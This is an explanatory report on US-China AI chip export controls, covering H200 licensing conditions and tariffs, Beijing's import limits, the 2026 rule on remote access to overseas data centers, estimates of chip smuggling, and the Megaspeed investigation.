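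Losing toolmakers' support had different results in two smaller cases. When the United States blacklisted the Chinese memory maker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and the company, which was just starting up, halted production within months. YMTC, which was already running a large fab, lost its American engineers in 2022 but recovered and went on to make more advanced memory. Neither company lost ASML's support, which would be harder to replace.

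Chinese fabs are preparing for a ban by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the gray market, according to James. They could also take parts from some machines to keep others running. SMIC can spare machines for this because Huawei's AI chips need at most a third of its advanced capacity. If SMIC prioritized those chips, it could lose many of its machines before AI chip production fell, though phone chip production would fall sooner.

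China's own immersion machines could not fill the gap soon. Even if Aishengna, the state-owned company that makes them, meets its target of 20 machines in 2027, its combined output for 2026 and 2027 would equal only 7% of the fleet that Chiu counts. The first machines are for testing rather than production. Many critical parts come from Japan, which could slow the program with its own export controls. The Financial Times compared an earlier Chinese machine, from a startup whose engineers Aishengna absorbed, to a model that ASML introduced in 2008.

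A repair ban would probably affect AI most through CXMT. China's supply of AI chips depends more on HBM than on logic wafers, and CXMT has to expand and improve its production quickly to replace foreign memory. It has less spare capacity than SMIC, and the bill would also cut it off from the tools for connecting stacked chips.

Chiu argues that BIS could limit servicing under existing rules, without waiting for Congress, and that continued servicing speeds up China's development of its own machines. But ASML's engineers are among the few outsiders who regularly enter Chinese fabs, so if a servicing ban kept them out, Washington and The Hague would know less about what the machines there are making. A license requirement could preserve some of this access if officials approved repairs at fabs that let ASML confirm they were making ordinary chips.

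## What do Washington and Beijing each demand when NVIDIA and AMD sell to China?

NVIDIA and AMD need two governments' permission to sell their better AI chips to Chinese companies. Since January 2026, Washington has been willing to license chips up to about the level of NVIDIA's H200 if the seller meets a long list of conditions and pays a 25% tariff. Beijing decides separately how many of those chips may enter the mainland, and it has let in far fewer than Chinese companies want. In November 2026 NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping them.

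### From blocking the H20 to allowing the H200

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA and AMD that they needed licenses to sell NVIDIA's H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 to China. NVIDIA had designed the H20 to stay just under the published export limits. NVIDIA said the government was worried that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China*. NVIDIA expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and AMD expected about $800 million. NVIDIA's actual charge was $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials. The losses were large because few buyers outside China wanted a deliberately weakened chip.

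The Trump administration changed course within months. In August 2025 both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these sales in exchange for licenses, Newsday reports. NVIDIA then sold few H20s because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025.

In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the U.S. government got 25%. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which Washington had blocked eight months earlier. Sales of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips remained banned. Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, when NVIDIA had roughly 700,000 in stock, according to Reuters figures in Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports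 to China*.

### What the January 2026 rule requires

BIS put the new policy into a rule that took effect on January 15, 2026. It reviews an application case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip was already on sale in the United States and the exporter certifies that:

- The chip has a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must also explain any changes to the model's specifications since launch.
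- The total computing power of that model sent to China and Macau is no more than 50% of what American customers have received for use in the United States since its launch.
- The sales will not delay American customers' orders for advanced chips or take foundry capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States will test samples from every shipment there, before export.
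- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence users, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and nobody in the sale is on the Entity List.
- The buyer screens its own customers to keep those users from gaining remote access. The exporter gives BIS a list of intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on the weights of models trained on them to users the license application did not name, unless BIS agrees.
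- The exporter has described the physical security at the buyer's site.

The 50% limit applies to each model separately. If American customers had received a million H200s, NVIDIA could send half a million to China. A chip sold only in China, as the H20 was, would have a limit of zero, so designers couldn't use the new route for another China-only product.

The condition on American supply is harder to meet with new chips than with old stock, because TSMC's advanced production lines already have more orders than they can fill. The rule mentions foundry capacity but not HBM, which is also scarce, so NVIDIA could finish H200s for China with dies it already had and still use memory needed for an American customer's chips.

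The laboratory can confirm that a chip is no more powerful than its maker claims, but it cannot confirm who will use it. BIS depends largely on what Chinese buyers tell NVIDIA about the end user, because American officials cannot inspect a site in China without Beijing's cooperation.

The condition on model weights could affect more than the military. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would require Alibaba to get BIS's consent before publishing a model trained on licensed H200s.

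### Can the government charge for permission to export?

Under the US Constitution, "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The 15% arrangement looked a lot like such a tax because the payment rose with the value of the exports. The government may charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the cargo's value rather than on the exporter's use of the harbor. The law that gives BIS its licensing powers also bars it from charging a fee to consider a license application.

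NVIDIA and AMD agreed to pay, which is the best defense of the arrangement, but they did so to get licenses, so the payment was voluntary only in a limited sense. Because both companies wanted the licenses, they had little reason to sue, and anyone else would have struggled to show a court that the payment harmed them. NVIDIA told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published a regulation putting the arrangement into law.

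The 25% payment is instead an import tariff, a kind of tax the Constitution allows. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and NVIDIA brings the chips bound for China into the United States first, where it pays the tariff, has the chips tested and then exports them. The government imposed the tariff under a trade law on national security, using the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

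NVIDIA cannot avoid the tariff by shipping H200s directly from Taiwan to China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that only exports from the United States get the easier review, so BIS would still presume denial for a direct shipment.

This route strengthens the government's legal position, but perhaps not enough. The tariff exempts chips for American data centers, so it falls mainly on chips that will soon be re-exported, and a court could decide that it is an export tax. US customs law also normally refunds duties on re-exported goods, so the tariff raises money from these chips only if the government withholds the refund. The laboratory test does give the government a security reason to bring the chips through the United States, although an American-approved laboratory in Taiwan could presumably do the same test.

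### What does Beijing want?

China's government has made demands of both NVIDIA and its customers. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Washington said it would allow H20 sales again, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and it has publicly rejected kill switches. A location check that reassures Washington could give Beijing a reason to ban the chip.

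The antitrust case puts the two governments' demands in more direct conflict. In 2020 China approved NVIDIA's purchase of Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment, on the condition that NVIDIA keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. In 2022 US export controls began to forbid some of those sales. In September 2025, during US-China trade talks, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that NVIDIA had broken the antimonopoly law and the conditions of the Mellanox approval, but gave no details. The law allows fines of up to 10% of a company's sales in the previous year, so Beijing can threaten a large penalty even if all NVIDIA did was obey US export controls.

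Pressure on buyers has probably affected sales more. Chinese officials urged companies to avoid the H20 in 2025, and then reportedly told the largest ones to stop ordering a weaker NVIDIA product, the RTX Pro 6000D. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, according to a report by The Information described in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Officials wanted the companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, which means running finished models.

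This division makes sense for Beijing. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips suggests that Chinese developers need NVIDIA most for training. Huawei can serve the inference market more easily, and those sales help it pay for better chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on NVIDIA.

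### How many H200s have reached China?

Reuters reported in May 2026 that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that more buyers had licenses by mid-July, but NVIDIA had delivered almost no chips. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of the chips Washington allowed each company to buy had to stay outside mainland China.

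| What the figure counts | H200 chips | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' orders by December 2025 | More than 2 million | Fox Business |
| American allowance for each licensed buyer | Up to 100,000 | James |
| Chips stored in Hong Kong, early November 2026 | About 600,000 | AsiaOne |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as of July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 | AsiaOne |
| Chips received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 | AsiaOne |

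The number of licensed H200s inside the mainland is therefore probably in the tens of thousands. The two governments' rules differ on Hong Kong, where chips are stockpiled. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so moving the chips there requires an American license. But Hong Kong has its own customs system, so the chips can wait there until Beijing lets them into the mainland.

The stockpile figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's accounts. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That would pay for only about 90,000 chips. NVIDIA may still own most of the stored chips, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile.

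Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, announced on November 17 that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before Kress's announcement and that NVIDIA reinstated him later that month. In early December, BIS's January rule still allowed H200 licenses, but NVIDIA had announced no plan to resume shipments.

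Chinese companies are also buying weaker chips that comply with US export controls. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of NVIDIA's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined sticker price above $35 billion. If each card's TPP is just below the 4,800 threshold, 3 million of them would have about as much arithmetic power as 900,000 H200s. They would be less useful for training large models, but they could run a great many models that have already been trained.

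### Should American buyers come first?

Some members of Congress want the law to give American customers priority. Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act would have required sellers to certify that American buyers had the first chance to buy advanced chips before those chips were exported to China or other embargoed countries. The Senate included it in its annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final version that December. NVIDIA opposed the act, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the customers that would have received priority, reportedly supported it.

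BIS's January rule has a similar aim, but it gives American buyers less power to enforce it. NVIDIA certifies to BIS that its exports won't delay American buyers' orders, but a startup that has waited four months for chips cannot easily check this. Under the GAIN AI Act, the startup would have had a legal right to buy first. In Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans*, Senator Elizabeth Warren says she wants Huang to explain in public why NVIDIA would favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies that need its chips.

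A first-refusal law would restrict sales of some chips to China more than others. American companies would probably buy every Blackwell on offer, so for that chip the law would work much like a ban. Many of them would pass up the H200, which is two generations behind NVIDIA's newest products, and any they declined could still go to China.

In July 2026 Banks got a broader bill, his AI OVERWATCH Act, into the Senate's 2027 defense bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The version that a House committee approved in January would let Congress review and block chip licenses for China, much as it can with large arms sales. Faisal reported in early December that Congress was also moving to ban Blackwell sales to China.

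### Does selling to China help the United States?

Supporters of the sales say they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Most AI developers write their programs with NVIDIA's software tools, and every company that switches to Huawei's chips helps improve Huawei's tools. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Huang has called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country." NVIDIA also says that sales to vetted Chinese customers support American jobs, and that its critics are unintentionally helping foreign competitors on US blacklists.

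For this to work, NVIDIA's chips have to replace Huawei's, but at present they mostly seem to add to them. Huawei could probably sell all its chips even if NVIDIA were free to export, because a memory shortage limits how many it can make and Chinese demand is very strong. By late October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Beijing can also limit China's dependence by rationing H200s and reserving inference for domestic chips. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that by the time BIS eased its policy, Trump's AI adviser David Sacks was already saying that China was "rejecting" the H200.

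The argument that Chinese sales pay for American research has also weakened, at least for NVIDIA. On the call announcing the halt, Kress said a backlog of orders for newer chips would keep the latest export rules from hurting the company's overall revenue.

Opponents worry most about what China would do with the computing power. Some Democratic senators warned that the chips could strengthen China's military, cyberattacks and manufacturing. David Feith, a former National Security Council official, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that export controls were important for preserving American advantages (Feith, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, 2026). Many Republicans agree. At the December 3 hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, *Transcript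 of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so 600,000 H200s would equal about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's 2026 output, but less than 3% of what it expects from NVIDIA's. Selling the stored H200s to China would therefore take fairly little computing power from American buyers and help Chinese buyers a great deal. The sales might be justified if they made China dependent on NVIDIA for the long term, but Beijing has spent most of the past year making sure that doesn't happen.

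## Are chipmakers responsible for who rents computing power on their chips?

Chipmakers have been partly responsible since November 19, 2026. A seller of AI chips needs a US license if it knows, at the time of the sale, that the data center receiving them will provide a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies. If the data center takes on Chinese tenants later, its owner or operator needs the license. Before that date, a Chinese company could legally rent abroad almost any chip that US rules stopped it from buying.

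### Why Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

In early 2026, a Chinese developer could not simply have 2,000 B300s delivered to a subsidiary in Malaysia, because of BIS's headquarters test. But it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian-owned company, so that no chip would enter China or belong to a Chinese company. The developer's engineers in Beijing would upload their code and training data, run the job for a few months and download the finished model.

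This was legal because the EAR mostly govern the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS advised in 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR and repeated that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Renting has some advantages for Washington over selling, because the chips stay outside China and the operator can cut off a customer. But nobody can take back a model that the customer has already downloaded. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) quotes Republican congressman Michael Lawler telling Congress that cloud access gave China "a real tool to sidestep" US export controls.

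### Which rentals need a license?

BIS put the new control in section 744.24 of the EAR. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers AI chips under 3A090, the servers that contain them, the related "z" entries, and associated software and technology. It doesn't cover high-bandwidth memory on its own. It also doesn't cover chips below the 3A090 thresholds, so a Chinese company should still be able to rent any number of H20s abroad.

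Before shipping covered chips, an exporter has to answer three questions:

1. Will the data center provide computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran?
2. Will that computing power exceed 12 million TPP, added up across the chips?
3. Does the exporter know this, in the EAR's broad sense of knowing?

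If all three answers are yes, the exporter needs a license even if the data center is in Germany, and the de minimis rule does not remove that requirement.

BIS will review applications case by case, but it presumes denial when a Chinese company wants B300s for its own data center in Malaysia, so the rules still favor renting over buying. Renting inside the United States seems to fall outside the new control, because BIS describes the control as a restriction on overseas data centers and a chip that stays in the country is not an export.

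The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. ByteDance could therefore go on renting chips abroad to select TikTok videos. The exemption will be hard to police because the operator can see that the chips are busy, but not necessarily what they are computing. A company could rent 2,000 chips to rank products and use them at night to train a language model.

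### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

With each new generation, it takes fewer chips to reach the threshold. NVIDIA's B200, the chip before the B300, does about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold | Full eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,824 | 758 | 94 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 41 |
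| B300 | About 60,000 | About 200 | About 25 |

The Malaysian company that ordered 2,000 B300s would have about 120 million TPP, so it could rent a tenth of its chips to a Chinese developer without triggering this control. Those 200 chips cost about $8 million.

A tenant could do a lot with that much computing power. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model, released in December 2024. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H200, so 758 H200s could repeat the training in about five months. Much larger models would take too long to train. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the same chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, which was the threshold for the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

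Operators could stay below the threshold by splitting the chips among several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese customers from the rest.

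A tenant can also rent from several unrelated operators. If a Chinese company rented 750 H200s from each of ten operators, it would have 7,500 chips, and no operator would necessarily know about the other nine. Training one model across all ten sites would be difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but each site could run its own copy of a finished model. The threshold therefore limits training much more effectively than inference, even though BIS says it wants to restrict both for advanced models.

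### Who has to do what?

The chipmaker's duty depends on what it knows when it sells, while the operator's continues for as long as it has the chips. Take a data center that rents 1,000 B300s to a Chinese company:

| When the rental begins | Chip designer or server maker | Data center owner or operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planned before the chips ship | Needs a license if it knows of the plan | Has to identify its end users |
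| A year after delivery | Needs no new license for the completed sale | Needs a license for the change of use |
| Before November 19, 2026 | Has to consider the existing tenant before selling more chips | Needs a license by February 17, 2027 to continue |

The operator's duty also applies to a company that took no part in the original sale, such as one that buys the data center second-hand.

The new control may reach NVIDIA more directly than the license requirement for Malaysia, which falls on the server maker as the exporter. Section 744.24 also covers transfers within a country. If NVIDIA knows that a Chinese company will rent the finished servers, it may need its own license to deliver the chips to the server maker in Taiwan. Salespeople might then prefer not to ask who will rent the servers, but that would be self-blinding.

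After delivery, NVIDIA gets most of its information about tenants from the operator, which has the contracts, payment records and user accounts. Even the operator may see only a Singaporean reseller rather than the real user. It therefore makes sense to make the operator responsible for later changes. NVIDIA's leverage over the operator comes from future sales and support.

NVIDIA began using that leverage before BIS issued the rule. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a reported demand that foreign cloud providers earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider that meets this demand can't assume it complies with the rule, or vice versa. If revenue is proportional to chips, the Malaysian company could rent 980 of its 2,000 B300s to Chinese tenants and still satisfy NVIDIA, even though that is almost five times the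 legal threshold. A small provider that rented all of its 100 B300s to Chinese companies would not meet NVIDIA's demand, despite being well below the legal threshold.

### What happens to chips that Chinese companies already rent?

Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license, not just apply for one, so a slow decision from BIS could leave an operator without permission in February. BIS gave qualifying shipments already in transit a separate 30-day grace period.

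An operator that misses the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions". This puts its supply of new chips at risk but doesn't clearly prohibit it from using the old ones. BIS may have chosen a softer penalty because its authority over chips delivered years ago is less certain. For an operator that needs new hardware every year or two, losing its supply could still be worse than a fine.

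The rule also contains statements about whether earlier data center projects with Chinese tenants were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these statements "significant but contestable". If a license was required all along, some past sales by NVIDIA and server makers could be violations.

The disagreement is probably about how far the 2023 control on Chinese buyers reached. *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes the control as covering chips "destined for" a company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. That plainly includes chips for a Chinese cloud company's own data center in Malaysia, but less clearly includes chips for a Malaysian company that buys servers and rents all of them to one Chinese tenant. One could argue that the chips were destined for the tenant, particularly if the tenant chose the hardware and paid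 in advance.

Operators have a good defense in BIS's own record. BIS told them in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that selling computing capacity was outside the EAR. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) adds that BIS's May 2026 guidance let genuine data center operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, "until further notice", if they otherwise complied with the EAR. This record would make it hard to punish a company for an ordinary rental. An operator that was only a front for a Chinese buyer would have a much weaker defense.

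### Does BIS have the authority to regulate rentals?

The law behind the EAR, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the government control exports, re-exports and transfers of items within a foreign country. BIS's authority is clear when a seller is about to ship chips, because the agency has long restricted shipments based on what the recipient will do with them. Its authority is less clear when a data center that already has the chips signs a new tenant, because only data moves.

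BIS can reply that the EAR define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user, so an operator can transfer a server without moving it. The operator can answer that it still owns and runs the server, and that BIS said for years that renting out its capacity was not an export. The operator's argument seems at least credible, but a court may never fully consider it. The 2018 law exempts BIS from most of the usual grounds for suing a federal agency, and an operator that wants more NVIDIA chips has little reason to sue the office that licenses them.

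Congress could settle the question by passing Lawler's bill, the Remote Access Security Act, which would explicitly extend export control law to remote access. When BIS issued its rule, the House had passed the bill, but it had not become law. Opponents of the rule can cite the bill as evidence that BIS lacks the power now, since Lawler told Congress that existing physical controls don't cover remote access. That evidence is fairly weak, because legislators often write laws to remove doubt. Even if the bill became law, a later administration could still relax the rule, because the bill would mainly give BIS clearer authority.

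The rule's origins make its future harder to predict. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council ordered and wrote the rule. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The rule is probably still valid, since BIS issued it, but BIS will have to interpret terms that other officials drafted, such as "linked data centers."

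Trade talks could also change the rule. According to the Associated Press, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on one customer, Megaspeed, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

### Who loses business?

NVIDIA should lose little while chips are scarce, because it can sell a chip that one data center no longer wants to another.

Data center operators are more exposed because they have already paid for their hardware. If the Malaysian company had planned to rent half of its 2,000 B300s to a Chinese developer, it would have to get a license or find other tenants for about 800 of those chips, which cost around $32 million. Demand for computing power is so high that it could probably find them, though perhaps not on the same terms. The industry's losses will depend largely on how many licenses BIS grants, which is hard to predict from its promise of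 case-by-case review.

Governments that host these data centers also have a reason to check who the tenants are. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that the consequences could include import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. A country such as Malaysia could then lose chips for all its data centers because a few of them hid their tenants.

Chinese developers can apply for licenses through the operators they rent from, rent smaller amounts from more operators, or use chips in China. The last option is limited for now because the memory shortage restricts Huawei's output, so Huawei can't replace many of the rented NVIDIA chips. If BIS enforces the rule and grants few licenses, it could therefore reduce the computing power Chinese developers have for training. This could happen within months, well before Chinese factories could make up the difference.

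## How many restricted chips have reached China, and what happened to the companies involved?

By the end of 2025, smugglers had probably brought several hundred thousand AI chips into China in violation of US export controls. Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing power equals that of about 660,000 NVIDIA H100s, with a wide margin of error. Mainland China probably has tens of thousands of licensed H200s. US prosecutors have charged some of the people and small trading companies involved, but not NVIDIA. The biggest open case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought NVIDIA chips for data centers in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed denies sending any to China, and the US Justice Department said in November 2026 that it was leading a criminal investigation.

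### How researchers count smuggled chips

Nobody keeps official statistics on smuggled chips, so researchers infer the number from other evidence. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist made an early estimate for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank. Six weeks later, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (Wu and Olcott 2025), in the Financial Times, covered a few months of that year. Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published a broader estimate in April 2026. In September she added a comparison of trade records, which Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes.

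| Source | Period | What it counts | Figure | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median about 140,000 | Press reports, online listings and a probabilistic model |
| Wu and Olcott | Three months of 2025 | Value of NVIDIA chips | At least $1 billion | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Computing power in H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million (90% confidence), median 660,000 | Indictments and press investigations, plus an allowance for undetected smuggling |
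| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | Value of servers arriving from Malaysia | More than $3 billion | Gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records |

Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers gave figures, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and card listings about 400, which implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. That estimate could be too high, because a seller can advertise chips it doesn't have and two middlemen can advertise the same batch. It could also be too low, because the listings leave out chips already sold. CNAS itself called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

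Wu and Olcott's figure is a minimum, but it assumes that the contracts they saw led to deliveries. They found that Chinese buyers wanted the B200 chip most. If a server with eight of them cost about $500,000, $1 billion would buy 16,000 B200s, with the computing power of about 36,000 H100s. At that rate, smugglers would bring in the equivalent of nearly 150,000 H100s a year, about the same as the CNAS median for 2024.

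Epoch AI's April estimate starts with the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. One weakness is that missing chips may not be in China, even if an inspector cannot find them in Malaysia. The allowance for undiscovered smuggling is a bigger weakness. The median estimate implies that prosecutors and journalists have found a little under half of the total. If they have found only a fifth, the total is about 1.5 million, near the top of the estimate's range.

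The documented smuggled chips alone provide about a quarter as much computing power as the chips China bought legally or made itself. At the median estimate, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's total computing power, and at the top of the range, more than half.

Comparing trade records can point to smuggling even when no one has been caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could produce this gap because a smuggler has good reason to hide the destination from Malaysian and American officials, while the Chinese importer has much less reason to lie to Chinese customs. But lawful trade may also explain the gap. Chinese customs officials record imports by country of origin, so a server built in Malaysia and sold lawfully through Hong Kong can count as a Malaysian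 import in China's figures and as an export to Hong Kong in Malaysia's.

Adding these figures together would count some chips more than once. Even separately, they make the low end of the CNAS range look doubtful, because if smugglers moved only 10,000 chips in 2024, almost all the smuggling Epoch AI documented must have happened in other years.

### What Megaspeed bought and what NVIDIA checked

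Megaspeed rents out computing power. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had split from a Chinese gaming business in 2023 and had since bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA products. Because of BIS's headquarters test, Megaspeed's ownership matters as well as the location of its chips.

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) gave the official timeline in a joint statement on November 16. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who is not related to NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

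NVIDIA has given two reasons for cutting off Megaspeed. Jensen Huang told senators that the decision followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centers, where the company seemed reluctant to let NVIDIA examine "some of the boxes", according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). But in a call around August 2026, NVIDIA's general counsel, Tim Teter, told a White House official that the reason was bad publicity about Alice Huang, according to a person familiar with the call whom Bloomberg cited. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg's report. Both reasons could be true, but the first is much more serious, because a customer that keeps inspectors away from some of its equipment may be hiding where the rest of it is.

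In mid-November 2025, NVIDIA told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had accounted for all of Megaspeed's hardware. According to NVIDIA, US officials had also said that it did not have to stop doing business with Megaspeed. A month later, NVIDIA said it had checked more warehouses and found missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips it found.

Bloomberg found problems with these checks. NVIDIA told US officials that Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through NVIDIA's hardware partners than it actually had. NVIDIA also told officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. NVIDIA declined to comment on those two operators.

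The 50,000-chip discrepancy may reflect poor records at server makers rather than an attempt to mislead anyone. But an inventory check can overlook missing chips if the expected count is too low. If NVIDIA thought a customer had 80,000 chips when it really had 130,000, inspectors who found 80,000 would report that nothing was missing, wherever the other 50,000 were.

### Imports after the ban

In November 2025, five months after NVIDIA's ban, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips into Malaysia. Bloomberg found the shipments, worth about $787 million, in Malaysian trade records. If each chip is as powerful as a B300, they have the combined computing power of about 66,000 H100s. That is a tenth of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, though the import records don't show that any of these chips left Malaysia.

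NVIDIA's partners delivered the first GB300 systems in July 2025, so NVIDIA probably sold most of these chips after the ban, to a partner that then supplied Megaspeed. A company spokesman said the ban was still in force and that Commerce had since allowed NVIDIA to send Megaspeed parts and replacement components. Replacements seem unlikely to account for 17,544 chips of the newest generation. Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed was still an official NVIDIA Cloud Partner as of November 10, 2026.

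In a statement of December 23, 2025, Megaspeed said that six months of inspections by BIS, Malaysia's investment ministry and NVIDIA had found no evidence of illicit transfers (quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). NVIDIA said in November 2026 that the diversion claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year". Both denials rely on NVIDIA's own inspections, so they are not independent. A week later, the two departments confirmed that the criminal investigation was still open.

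The Commerce Department added Megaspeed to its Entity List on November 23, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Singapore is separately investigating the company for corporate fraud and for misleading suppliers.

No government has publicly shown that Megaspeed's chips are in China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA as of November 11. On the day of the Senate hearing, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Jensen Huang or NVIDIA, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

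### The chief executive's conflict of interest

The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026, that US intelligence agencies believe Alice Huang passed information to Beijing. China denies this, and Singapore's government said it had not investigated her over ties to China. Jensen Huang has admitted an affair with her. In written testimony, he said he never gave her confidential information, did not believe she was a spy and never received a US government briefing about her.

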